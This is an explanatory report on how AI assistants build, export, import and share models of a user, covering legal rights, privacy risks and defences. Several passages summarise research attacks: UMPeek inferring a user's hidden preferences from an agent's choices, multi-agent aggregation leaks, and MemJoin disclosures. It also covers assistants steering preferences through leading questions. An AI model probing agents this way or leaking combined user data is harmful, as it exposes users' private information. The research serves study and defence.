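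A leading question may also change the preference itself, since people sometimes form one only when asked. Mara may have had no view about dawn flights until the assistant told her she liked them. Her yes then becomes a stated preference in her record, which the assistant may cite the next time it asks. If it then offers her only early flights and she takes them, her bookings will seem to confirm the record, and a test against outcomes won't reveal the mistake.

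An assistant can reduce this risk by showing the real alternatives, varying their order and leaving out what it already believes. The options shown still affect what people choose, even when the wording is neutral. It therefore helps to save the exact question with the answer, and to keep offering Mara later flights now and then after she has said yes to an early one.

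## Moving a user model from one assistant to another

Suppose Mara's work assistant has asked her about early flights and saved her answer with the exact question. If she switches to another assistant, she can transfer some of the old one's information about her, but the question and the date of her answer may be lost. At the end of 2026, she has two main ways to move her user model. She can transfer her conversations for the new assistant to interpret, or she can ask the old assistant for a summary of her and paste it into the new one.

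### Getting the data out

ChatGPT and Claude both let users download their chat history. The option is under "Data controls" in ChatGPT and "Privacy" in Claude, according to Google's help page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Claude users can also choose a date range, and Anthropic emails them a download link that expires after 24 hours. They can't import the file into another personal Claude account, so they can't use it to combine two accounts.

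A ChatGPT export is a good backup but hard to use, according to *Open-source tool for improving ChatGPT data exports*, a programmer's post on OpenAI's forum. Each new export repeats the full history, so the programmer wrote software to pick out new or changed conversations.

Stored memories are separate from chats. Claude users can read theirs in the settings, or they can ask Claude for a word-for-word copy and paste it into another service.

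Even a complete transcript may leave out some of what an assistant used. *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026), a blog post by the software company Earendil, describes this problem for developers who build products on AI companies' models. The companies increasingly return the models' reasoning in encrypted form, and a model may read web pages the developer never sees. If Mara's travel program works this way, its transcript could include the dawn flight it recommended but not the fares it compared.

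### Importing a summary

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes four steps:

1. Mara copies a prompt from Claude's settings.
2. She pastes it into her old assistant, which writes a list of what it knows about her.
3. She removes anything she wants to keep private and pastes the rest into Claude.
4. Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries, which she can review.

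The feature "is a prompt", as Willison (2026) points out, so it works without the other company's cooperation. The prompt is an instruction to list every stored memory and anything else the assistant has learned from past chats, with dates where available and the user's own words where possible, and without summarising or omitting anything. It doesn't include an instruction to mark which entries the user stated and which the assistant inferred.

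DeepakNess (2026), a blogger, gave this prompt to Gemini and got more entries than expected. One entry, dated 1 March 2026, contained only the claim that the user works on a Mac, with no evidence for it. Another contained the claim that the user automates tasks with a program called n8n, along with some evidence that a reader can judge, namely that the user had asked for help with it.

Anthropic calls the import feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. But Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* lists people and places in the user's life among the things Claude remembers, so it is hard to predict which details Claude will keep. If Mara imported both "likes early starts" and "avoids mornings", Claude might keep the first because it concerns her job and drop the second. Without the conflict, Claude would have no sign that her preference depends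 on the day.

Google added a similar tool to Gemini in March, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026). This tool also supplies a prompt for the old assistant. The user pastes the answer into Gemini, which puts it in a new chat and uses its contents in later conversations.

### Importing conversations

Gemini also accepts the conversations themselves, in ZIP files of up to 5 GB. A user can upload five files a day, and processing may take up to a day. The old chats then appear in Gemini's chat list, where the user can search and continue them. According to Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini*, Gemini imports only the text, not project files or the images and files that the old assistant made. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity history and uses that data to improve its services, including by training AI models.

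With a transcript, the new assistant could catch a mistake that a summary would pass on as fact. ChatGPT's note "User likes Nirvana" was based on a request for similar bands, and the new assistant could read that request and judge for itself what it showed.

An assistant given the transcripts could correct a mistake in the user model, but it might also repeat the mistake or make new ones, such as storing an ignored suggestion as a user preference.

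A summary is also likely to be incomplete. In ForgetMeNot, researchers asked the assistants what they remembered, and every assistant mentioned less than it had stored. The import prompts are more detailed than that question and may draw out more. Anthropic's prompt asks the old assistant to confirm that its list is complete, but an assistant that has left something out may well confirm it anyway.

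Another risk of pasting a summary is that the new assistant may mistake the old one's guesses for things Mara said herself, because the text arrives in a message from her. If the new assistant had already reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, it could also mistake the imported copy for independent confirmation.

### When an import contradicts what is already there

Suppose Gemini has stored Mara's September message asking for nothing before ten, and she then imports an older record that she likes early starts. Gemini could keep both, replace one, or ask her. Google's and Anthropic's help pages don't explain what Gemini or Claude would do.

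| Import | What the new assistant does with it | If it contradicts existing memory |
|---|---|---|
| Summary into Claude | Extracts key information and saves separate entries | Documentation doesn't say |
| Summary into Gemini | Puts it in a new chat and remembers its contents | Documentation doesn't say |
| Conversations into Gemini | Adds them to the chat list | Documentation doesn't say, except that a repeated upload overwrites the earlier copies |

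The overwriting rule applies to copies of the same chats. If Mara uploads her history again in December, the rule keeps the imported version up to date, but it doesn't help Gemini choose between something she wrote in March and something she wrote in September.

Dates would help if the new assistant kept them. But the date requested in Claude's prompt is when the old assistant saved each memory, which may be long after the remark it is based on. Mara can reduce the risk by comparing the old assistant's list with the new assistant's memory before importing anything, and by adding the scope herself, for example "on working days, until September".

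### Choosing what to leave behind

Users may also want to move only part of their history. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes Selective Memory, an open-source tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit. The tool reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file and uses keywords and simple patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, including those about health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to redact, then downloads a clean file for the new service. The tool runs entirely on the user's device.

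CDT calls the tool a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act. Users must install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time, which could take days for someone with years of chats. Keyword rules can also miss a conversation that reveals an illness without naming it. Tech and Social Cohesion adds that the categories may not suit people in conflict zones, for whom a mention of religion or a protest could be more dangerous than a bank balance.

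The clean file suits services that accept conversations, as Google and Meta do. Claude's import takes a summary instead. The tool screens for sensitive content but doesn't check accuracy, so a wrong record about Mara's mornings would pass through. If she removed a conversation about her bad back, the new assistant might see that she had stopped booking early trains but not that pain was the reason.

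### One store for several assistants

An import copies Mara's records only once, so if she keeps using both assistants, their records will start to diverge again. A *preference store* avoids this by keeping one record outside the assistants, where several of them can read it.

The best-known proposal is the Human Context Protocol, described in *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025). It would let people write their preferences in ordinary language, share selected parts with different AI systems, and withdraw access later. The paper includes a working prototype. *Position*, a version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that robust personalisation will require such a protocol.

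Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) sets out a design in more detail. It reports on a workshop that Stanford organised with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon Web Services, and describes five parts:

| Part | What it does | Example for Mara's Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Keeps readable entries with a date, source, category and confidence level | "Likes early starts", from Mara's message of 3 March |
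| Authorisation service | Checks which categories each program may read, and for how long | The travel program may read travel preferences until Monday |
| Context router | Selects the least information the task needs | It sends her preferred flight times but not her home address |
| Audit log | Records who read or changed each entry | Mara can see that the travel program read two entries |
| Interface | Lets assistants search, add, update and delete entries | The travel program proposes a new entry after the booking |

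In this design, no outside program gets the whole store. Each request passes through the permission check, and Mara can revoke access at any time. However, narrow permissions can hide half of a conflict. If the store files "likes early starts" under work and "avoids mornings" under home, a program allowed to read only one category will treat that entry as a general preference, even though it applies only in that setting.

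### Why the designers favour stated preferences

Companies now mostly use people's behaviour to infer what they want, and Shah and colleagues object that users have little control over the result. Asking people used to be impractical because software couldn't do much with an answer such as "I'll get up early for a client but not for an internal call". Language models can use such answers directly.

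Stanford HAI adds that behaviour shows recent habits better than long-term goals. A system that learns from clicks tends to learn what gets a reaction, which may not be what helps the person. Stanford HAI's design therefore keeps facts the user has declared strictly separate from the model's inferences, and lets users see and correct those inferences. This is meant to prevent a passing phase from becoming a permanent part of someone's profile.

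Stated preferences are incomplete. Mara has never told anyone where she likes to sit, and Slovic's review suggests that she may not have a preference until someone asks. Few people will fill in a long form about themselves, and the workshop report acknowledges that earlier personal data stores struggled because they relied on users to keep adding information. It proposes collecting preferences during ordinary conversations, with permission, and also storing inferences, labelled as such.

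One of its examples shows how much a store would depend on inference. Alice, a pupil, moves from one maths program to another and shares a profile that rates her at 0.92 for linear equations and 0.48 for word problems. The first program calculated those figures from her work, and they are probably more useful than her own estimate of her ability. The profile also gives the date of the last assessment and the program's confidence in it, so the second program can weight the figures accordingly.

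If Mara says she likes early starts and her bookings suggest otherwise, the store can label one record as stated and the other as inferred, but the labels don't determine which one to use. The workshop report lists conflict handling among the store's tasks without giving a rule for it.

Permissions also don't catch errors. In another of the report's examples, a boy's parents share his vaccination record with a new clinic. The record was last updated on 2 February 2026 but lists a flu jab from 12 October 2026. This is presumably a mistake in an invented example, but a real store would need to check for such mistakes.

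### A shared connection without a shared meaning

Assistants also need a way to connect to a store. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a standard way for AI programs to use outside data and tools. A memory server that uses MCP gives the assistant a list of its operations, such as "search memories", and the input each one needs. The assistant's language model chooses an operation, and the server returns the result, often as plain text.

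*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) suggests using MCP to make memory portable. Each app could run its own memory server, or all the apps could read from and write to a hub the user chooses. The paper recommends a standard profile for memory servers, so that every app would offer and request memories in the same way.

MCP specifies how to send the request and the answer, but the people who build each server decide what a memory contains. One server might use "confidence: 0.8" for the probability that a record is correct, and another for how strongly Mara holds the preference. A common list of fields would fix that, but the travel program would still have to work out whether Monday's meeting counts when a record reads "fine with early flights if the meeting matters". Vadnere and Lonarkar's pilot suggests that rewriting such records more clearly may do little to increase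 agreement between models on the facts.

The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that works on moving data between online services, has long used a common format to avoid building a separate converter for every pair of services. Five assistants would need 20 one-way converters between them, but only 10 if each had one to write the common format and one to read it. But the organisation suggests in *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) that AI may remove the need for an agreed format, because a language model can take in data in any form and work out what it contains.

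That is probably right about formats, since a model can read a list of flights whether it arrives as a table or an email. But being able to read any format doesn't settle what an ambiguous sentence means. The organisation has since developed a common format for exported AI conversations. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* says it covers messages, context and metadata. This format would help keep the evidence for a preference intact, but each assistant would still draw its own conclusions.

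### A test of a portable description

Another approach is to move a description of how a person tends to think. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) calls this a behavioural specification and tests it on 14 historical figures who wrote autobiographies.

Gulaya split each book in half. A program turned the first half into a document of about 5,000 words on the person's recurring patterns of judgement, such as putting spiritual integrity above social consequences. The language model then predicted how the person would respond to situations from the second half, which it hadn't been given. Five other models rated from 1 to 5 how closely each prediction matched what the person had written.

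The specification improved predictions overall, with most of the benefit of giving the model the whole first half of the book but about a twenty-fifth of the text. It helped most with people the model had little information about, which is encouraging for Mara, since no model was trained on information about her. Gulaya also tried giving the model another person's specification, and attributes the improvement to the right content rather than to just having a structured document.

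The specification helped most when the model had to interpret a situation, and could hinder it when it only had to recall a fact. So a description might help the travel program judge whether Mara would get up at four for a client, but it would be a poor substitute for a record of her passport's expiry date.

The specification also nearly eliminated hedging, so the model rarely declined to commit to an answer. This helps when the specification is right, but when a person's records conflict for a good reason, a model that hedges less may hide the conflict. A specification is also a summary, so it can carry the mistakes of the program that wrote it, although Gulaya's system can trace a pattern back to the passages that support it.

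The test also differs considerably from Mara's situation. It used autobiographies, which are long, reflective accounts by one author, whereas her assistants have scattered requests about flights and alarms. Gulaya built the system being tested, and language models did the scoring. The study added specifications to four commercial memory systems, but it measured how well a model predicted each person, not whether two assistants with conflicting records would come to agree.

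### Who would want this to work

Import tools bring in customers, so companies have a clear reason to build them. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting Gemini's import tools in late November. Companies have less reason to help people leave or to let a rival read their records every day. Stanford HAI points out that the companies best placed to build a rich record of a person also gain the most from keeping it to themselves. In *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), the Data Transfer Initiative welcomes new tools, including one from the company Fabric that turns exported chats into context for AI agents on the user's own computer. But it worries that companies will return to trapping users through their data, as older online services did.

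Supporters reply that demand has changed. Stanford HAI argues that agents increasingly work across several apps, so a shared record saves people from explaining themselves to each one. Earlier stores, such as Solid pods, gave users control over their data but were awkward to run and had few compatible apps. Supporters also propose changing the incentives. Moure and colleagues want to use existing data rights as fully as possible, and to build in security from the start, as American banks have done with a common standard for sharing account data.

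The first reply is a better explanation of why users might want a store than of why a leading company would open its records to one. Copy-and-paste imports avoid this problem because the user moves the information, but they work only as well as the old assistant's answer.

### What the law covers

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and to pass it to another company. This right applies when the company processes the data automatically, on the basis of consent or a contract. People can also have the first company send the data directly to the other where that is technically feasible.

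The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that the right covers data the user provided and data the company observed, but not what the company inferred. European data protection authorities made the same distinction in 2017 guidance. Article 20 therefore covers Mara's message about early starts and the log of her alarms, but not the home assistant's conclusion that she "avoids mornings". The AI Downside adds that the right often doesn't cover an assistant's own answers either, and that the law rarely forces a company to provide an export button.

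The law protects Mara's access to the evidence, whereas a pasted summary mainly gives her the conclusions. She could request the conclusions under Article 15 of the GDPR, a separate right of access to personal data, which can include inferences about her. But Article 15 doesn't require a company to send them to a competitor.

Article 20 doesn't require the new company to accept the data either. In April 2026, Google's import tools were unavailable in the European Economic Area, where Article 20 applies, and in Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

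A newer EU law, the Data Act, has given people access to data from connected products since September 2025. It covers virtual assistants when they interact with such a product. If Mara tells a smart speaker to move her alarm, the data from that command may be covered. A chat about why she finds mornings difficult would not be covered, and the Act excludes information that a company infers from the data.

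California's privacy law goes further, counting inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must generally disclose these inferences on request. A Californian in Mara's position could therefore ask for the inference "avoids mornings", though the company wouldn't have to explain how it reached that conclusion if the explanation would reveal a trade secret.

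## What sharing a user model reveals

European law entitles Mara to her alarm log, and she can give it to any assistant that accepts it. Most methods for resolving conflicts would work better if she did. A resolver needs each record's scope and provenance, and preferably the message behind it, all of which reveal more about her than the words "avoids mornings". Someone has to learn something about both assistants' records even to find out that they disagree.

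### When a record changes setting

According to Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of *contextual integrity*, a transfer of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) lists five parameters of a transfer: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the conditions of transfer, such as confidentiality or use for a single purpose.

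The home assistant's record that Mara "avoids mornings" began as alarm and delivery times. If the home assistant passes the record to her work assistant, four of the five parameters change:

| Parameter | Alarm data reaching the home assistant | Record reaching the work assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mara | Mara |
| Sender | Mara, by setting alarms and moving deliveries | The home assistant |
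| Recipient | The home assistant and its company | The work assistant, its company and perhaps Mara's employer |
| Type of information | Times | A general claim about her habits |
| Conditions of transfer | For running her alarms and deliveries | None, unless someone sets them |

Mara never kept her alarms secret, but she set them to wake up, not to tell her employer about her habits. A narrower transfer might suit both home and work. With her approval, the home assistant could pass on "no calls before ten on Saturdays" for use only in scheduling, without the alarm log.

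Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants. Six thought mainly of the assistant as the recipient of what they shared, and found it easier to tell things to an assistant than to a person, often because it wouldn't judge them. Three thought mainly of the company that stores the data, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted.

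Memory made a remark about one task available in all later ones. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives a more serious example, in which a model shares details of an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

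### Fragments that add up

Several harmless records can reveal something sensitive when combined, so checking each record for sensitive content isn't enough. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. One matches customer numbers to names, another has a list of the medical products each customer bought, and the third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that a customer named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for heart trouble.

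The researchers wrote 119 scenarios in which no agent had enough information to make the inference alone. An attacking program questioned the agents one at a time. It began with a correct plan of what to ask, so the results approximate the most such an attacker could learn. The researchers also included harmless requests that required combining answers in the same way. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of attacks that failed completely, and the second is the share of harmless requests that succeeded.

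| How the agents decided whether to answer | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each considered only its own data | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Each also estimated what the questioner knew and wanted | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| They shared their question histories and voted | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Voting, in which any one agent could veto an answer, stopped most attacks without blocking additional harmless requests. But it requires the agents to share a log of who asked what. If Mara's home assistant told her work assistant which questions a clinic had asked, the work assistant would learn that she was dealing with a clinic. Even the best defence both blocked the attack and completed the matching harmless request in only 62% of pairs.

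A single assistant can combine fragments of information about a user even when no attacker is involved. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases. For example, a user might save the date of an appointment, later mention the code used to book it, and then find a directory that lists the code under a counselling programme. When the user asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant may name the programme, although the task doesn't require it.

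The researchers tested six memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and counted a case only if at least two of three answers stated the sensitive fact in full. That happened in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 23% when the model had the complete conversations. They then tried five protections on two of the systems:

| Protection | A-Mem: cases disclosed | A-Mem: tasks completed | MemGPT: cases disclosed | MemGPT: tasks completed |
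|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.2% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| An instruction to protect privacy | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
| Masking personal details | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Replacing names and codes that link records | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
| Retrieving only one record | 0% | 13.2% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0% | 27.8% | 0.3% | 28.1% |

Filtering looks best, but most of its gain in completed tasks came from tasks that required leaving out unrelated personal information. The filter also had a description of what each task permitted, which a real assistant may not have.

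Several of these protections would stop a resolver from working. With only one record, it would have no conflict to detect. Without the names and codes that link records, it might be unable to match two records about Mara, and masking could remove the details it has to compare. Filtering suits a resolver better because it leaves the records intact, but it protects Mara only from whoever receives the answer, not from the company that now holds all her records.

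### Reading a user model from an agent's choices

An outsider may not need to see any records. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, built an attack called UMPeek for someone who deals with a person's agent in the ordinary way, such as a collaborator or a service provider. The attacker never asks about the agent's memory. To find out what someone eats, it would work like this:

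1. It asks the agent to suggest a restaurant, without mentioning diet. If the agent picks vegetarian places, the attacker forms the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian.
2. It repeats the request to see whether the agent makes the same kind of choice.
3. It changes the task, for example by asking the agent to arrange catering.
4. It accepts the hypothesis only if the choices support it and none contradicts it.

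The researchers ran 16,323 test interactions on each of three memory programs, with up to 16 follow-up requests per interaction. They scored each attack from 0 to 1, based on both how many of its claims were right and how many of the facts available to the agent it found. UMPeek scored 0.62, and the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.10. Several of the earlier attacks were designed to extract stored text, which the agents in this test never displayed. On a smaller set of cases, UMPeek, which adapts its requests to the agent's answers, scored 0.65, while a fixed list of about as many requests scored 0.28.

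Li and colleagues also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented users and 20 facts per service. UMPeek recovered half of the facts with at most three requests per fact. In one case, it requested lesser-known places in Iceland and correctly inferred an interest in travel photography from suggestions that would suit a photographer. The researchers first confirmed that the services had kept these facts, so the result doesn't show what share of a whole user model would leak.

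A record can reach people who have no access to the assistant that received it. Suppose the home assistant shares the record "avoids mornings" with the work assistant, which then stops offering clients meetings before ten. A client's scheduling program could infer the preference after a few requests.

Defences that checked each answer separately did little against repeated requests. After 16 follow-ups, one still let UMPeek reach about 65% of the score it achieved with no defence, and another let it reach 90%. A stronger defence compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without personalisation, and withheld choices once the differences revealed too much. It cut UMPeek's average score to 0.19, but the agent scored only 0.48 on a set of multiple-choice tasks, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 under the weaker defences. No setting of this defence both stopped the attack and kept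 the agent as useful as before. This trade-off is hard to avoid because the choices that suit Mara also reveal her preferences.

### What a conflict gives away

Suppose Mara's work assistant has recorded that she plans to stay in her job, but her home assistant, which has been helping her apply for other jobs, has recorded that she plans to leave. A resolver tells the work assistant only that the two records conflict. Because the only possible answers are "stay" and "leave", the work assistant can infer that the other record says she plans to leave.

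A conflict reveals less about what the other record contains when the question has more possible answers. The conflict still suggests that Mara presents herself differently at work and at home, which may interest an employer more than either record does. Excluding sensitive topics from the comparison helps only if the same topics are excluded for everyone, because if Mara alone excludes her career plans, the exclusion is also a clue.

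No published study appears to have measured how much people lose through this leak, but some people separate their assistants on purpose. One person Taheri and colleagues interviewed uses different assistants for business and personal life, plus separate accounts for a hobby and individual clients. This participant would rather correct an assistant that has too little information than untangle one that has mixed things up. A resolver that treated every difference between those accounts as an error would undo that separation.

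Resolving a conflict can also expose information about people other than the user. Another participant did research for clients, and an assistant stored one client's details as the participant's own. A resolver that compared this record with another assistant's could reveal those details.

### How people react to inferences about them

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. The researchers' software extracted facts from each person's messages, drew inferences from those facts, and linked each inference to the messages it came from. Participants rated 215 inferences in total, usually 12 each. They chose half of these, and the software chose the rest because they were sensitive.

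Most of the inferences didn't bother the participants, who rated 77% as accurate and gave an average comfort rating of 4 out of 5. However, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort with intrusive inferences averaged 3.2 when they were unsurprising and 1.7 when they were surprising.

Participants didn't find every accurate inference acceptable. They considered 166 inferences accurate but saw little use in ChatGPT knowing 23 of them. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Participants were also more protective of inferences about their relationships than about their interests.

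Their comfort varied widely with who would use an inference and for what purpose. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings don't show which of the two mattered more. The study also had no question about passing an inference to another assistant. Mara's travel program is probably most like the outside tools, so she might accept her home assistant holding a conclusion but object to the travel program using it.

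Participants wanted to correct or withdraw wrong inferences and to restrict the use of some accurate ones. They also wanted inferences to expire if they were useful only for a particular task. Some wanted to approve any transfer to a third party. Seeing the messages behind an inference helped participants decide what to do with it. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that approving every action by an outside tool could become too much work.

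Users can find it hard to decide in advance what an assistant should remember. Taheri and colleagues discussed with eight of their participants a control for choosing whether an assistant should remember a particular message, and four rejected it. One said it was impossible to define beforehand when a fact would be relevant.

The 18 people in the inference study were mostly young and familiar with AI. They were also reacting to conclusions from research software, and these may differ from the conclusions that ChatGPT stores.

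### Sharing only broad categories

A preference store such as the Human Context Protocol can limit who reads a record, and CDT's tool can remove sensitive conversations before a move. People can also share less detail. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people share their web browsing at three levels: a detailed history, keywords, or categories from a fixed list. The categories can't include the name of an illness or a town unless someone has put it on the list.

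Eight people browsed the web as 20 invented characters. A travel-planning agent then proposed trips for each character, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the plans from 1 to 5.

| What the travel agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 |
| Profile only (name, age, date of birth, gender and address) | 3.30 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 26 | 3.73 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 256 | 3.96 |
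| Profile and categories from a list of 810 | 4.20 |
| Profile and keywords (best version) | 4.27 |
| Profile and detailed history | 4.32 |

Maeda and colleagues report that the most detailed categories achieved 97.2% of the full history's performance. That figure makes the loss look smaller than it is, because by the same calculation the profile alone achieved 76% and no data achieved 53%. The full history added 1.02 points to the profile's score and the most detailed categories added 0.90, so those categories lost about 12% of the history's added benefit. The broadest categories lost 58%. Gemini's scores also matched human ratings only moderately well.

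The travel agent always received the person's name and address along with the categories, so it knew whose interests they were. Although Puda is meant to run under the user's control, the prototype sent the detailed history to a cloud model, GPT-5 nano, to choose the categories. The researchers expect smaller models to be able to do this on users' own devices in future.

Categories may be enough for suggesting a holiday, but they are less useful for settling a conflict. If one assistant shared "early riser" and another shared "late riser", the labels would still conflict because they leave out the days on which each applies.

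### Sharing answers instead of records

The travel program could ask the home assistant whether the 6:10 would suit Mara and receive only a "no". Many people already limit what they tell assistants similarly. When Taheri and colleagues asked participants whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One asks for text without unnecessary asterisks, which a screen reader would read aloud.

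A single answer reveals little, but a program can combine several answers to learn more. Suppose Mara's earliest acceptable departure could be any of the 32 quarter-hours from 5:00 to 12:45. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, so five questions are enough to find it. Limiting the number of questions would make this harder, but it would also restrict honest programs.

The travel program also can't assess an answer without the evidence behind it. It can't tell that the "no" was based on Mara's Sunday alarms, or that a second assistant's "no" was based on the same alarms.

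### Comparing records in private

Cryptographers have developed protocols that let two parties check whether their values match without showing them to each other. These protocols can't keep a yes-or-no answer private from the other party, who can work it out from the result, as happened with Mara's career plans. With 32 possible departure times, a mismatch rules out only one, but a dishonest assistant could repeat the comparison with different times until it found a match.

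These protocols compare exact values, but assistants usually store memories as sentences. Each assistant would first have to turn its sentences into answers to the same question, and the protocol can't detect when an assistant misreads them.

If Mara can export both sets of records, software on her own device can compare them and show the conflicts only to her. She can then correct a record, specify where it applies, or leave both as they are. Neither company learns about a conflict from the comparison itself, although a company will see any change she makes to its own records. The main drawback is that the comparison is incomplete, because the exports and summaries leave out much of what the assistants use.

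### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* is a way of adding randomness to a result to limit what anyone can learn from it about one person. A privacy parameter, ε, sets the limit, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. For a yes-or-no record, no report may be more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other.

The simplest method is *randomised response*. An assistant reports its real answer with the probability below, and otherwise reports the opposite:

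**probability of reporting the real answer = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)**

With ε = 1, each assistant gives its real answer 73% of the time. Suppose the work and home assistants both hold the answer "yes". Their reports match if both give their real answer or both give the opposite, which happens about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). With ε = 3, each gives its real answer 95% of the time, and their reports match 91% of the time.

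| ε | Real answer reported | Reports match when the records agree | Reports match when the records conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 39% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 9% |

If the assistants really disagree on 20% of questions, then with ε = 1 their reports will conflict on 44%, and 72% of those conflicts will be false alarms. With ε = 3, only 28% of conflicts will be false alarms, but the reports then hide very little. Someone who considered both answers equally likely and then saw a "yes" could be 95% sure that it was the assistant's real answer.

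Repeated answers can reveal more about the user. If an assistant answers the same question three times with fresh randomness and ε = 1 each time, the reports together can reveal as much as a single report with ε = 3. The assistant could avoid this by saving its first random report and always repeating it, but any error in that report would then be permanent.

Noise works much better for statistics about many people. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 10,000 users avoid mornings, and the true number is 4,000. Each user's assistant sends one report with ε = 1. On average, about 4,540 reports will be "yes", from 73% of the 4,000 and 27% of the other 6,000. Because the company knows how often reports are wrong, it can estimate the true share, usually to within about two percentage points of 40%. The random errors largely cancel out, and no one user's answer has much effect on the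 total.

The resolver has only Mara's record, so there are no errors in other records to cancel out the error in hers. The noise is also designed to hide any one person's answer, which is what the resolver needs.

Even a well-protected statistic can support a guess about a particular user. If most people who snooze their weekend alarms avoid mornings, a company that knows she snoozes hers can infer that she probably avoids mornings too. Monteiro and colleagues point out that differential privacy can't fully prevent harms from inference and from combining information.

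It could still help resolvers indirectly. Confusion matrices are statistics about many people, so companies that know the true answers for some users could pool their sources' error rates with added noise. Software on Mara's device could then apply those rates to her own records. Her records would need no noise because they would never leave the device.

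## Whether the assistants should agree

Even if Mara could merge her assistants' records easily and privately, she would still have to decide whether to. Agreement can mean that the assistants hold the same records, give the same answers about her, or only act in compatible ways. These kinds of agreement have different arguments in their favor, and the arguments against agreement leave at least one kind open.

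### Correcting and inspecting one record

One argument for a shared record is that it saves work. It has three premises:

1. Every user model contains mistakes.
2. Mara is often the only person who can recognise them.
3. If three assistants hold the same mistake separately, she has to find and correct it three times.

With a shared record, she would correct it once.

The third premise is the weakest, because separate assistants often make different mistakes. If only the home assistant applies Mara's weekend alarms to working days, she has one correction to make whether or not the records are merged. Merging them would spread the mistake to the other two assistants and remove the disagreement that might have alerted her. Supporters of merging can reply that a mistake in all three assistants would cause trouble sooner, so she would notice it sooner. They can also point out that some mistakes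 are common to all the assistants. If Mara moves house, they all have the wrong address on the same day. A shared record saves a lot of work in that case, but little when one assistant has made an odd inference.

A second argument is that Mara has to be able to read the assistants' models of her to oversee them. At present she would have to visit three memory pages, each of which may leave things out. A shared record would give her one page, with any contradictions side by side.

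However, the page might not show everything that affects the assistants' behaviour, since they could add their own assumptions or interpret the same sentence differently. Software on Mara's device could also put three separate records on one page, but it could show only what the companies let her export, whereas a shared store contains everything it supplies to the assistants. The shared store loses that advantage if the assistants also keep private notes. The argument therefore supports complete exports at least as strongly as it supports a shared record.

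### Acting together

Suppose Mara wants a weekly Portuguese lesson with a tutor who comes to her flat. The work assistant has to keep an hour free in her calendar, and the home assistant has to book the tutor. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the economic theory of teams for problems like this. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information.

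Mara slightly prefers evening lessons, and a lesson is worth nothing if she can't attend:

| | Tutor comes in the morning | Tutor comes in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Work assistant keeps a morning free | 8 | 0 |
| Work assistant keeps an evening free | 0 | 10 |

Agreeing on the worse plan is much better than disagreeing. If each assistant chose at random, the average would be only 4.5. The worse plan can also last, because once both assistants plan for mornings, either one would lower the result from 8 to 0 by switching alone. The work assistant should choose evenings only if it thinks the home assistant is more than 44% likely to do the same.

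The case for coordination is strong even when each assistant has good evidence. Suppose mornings are worth 10 and evenings 8 in half the weeks, and the values are reversed in the other half. Each assistant can identify the better time from its own records in 80% of weeks, and their mistakes are independent.

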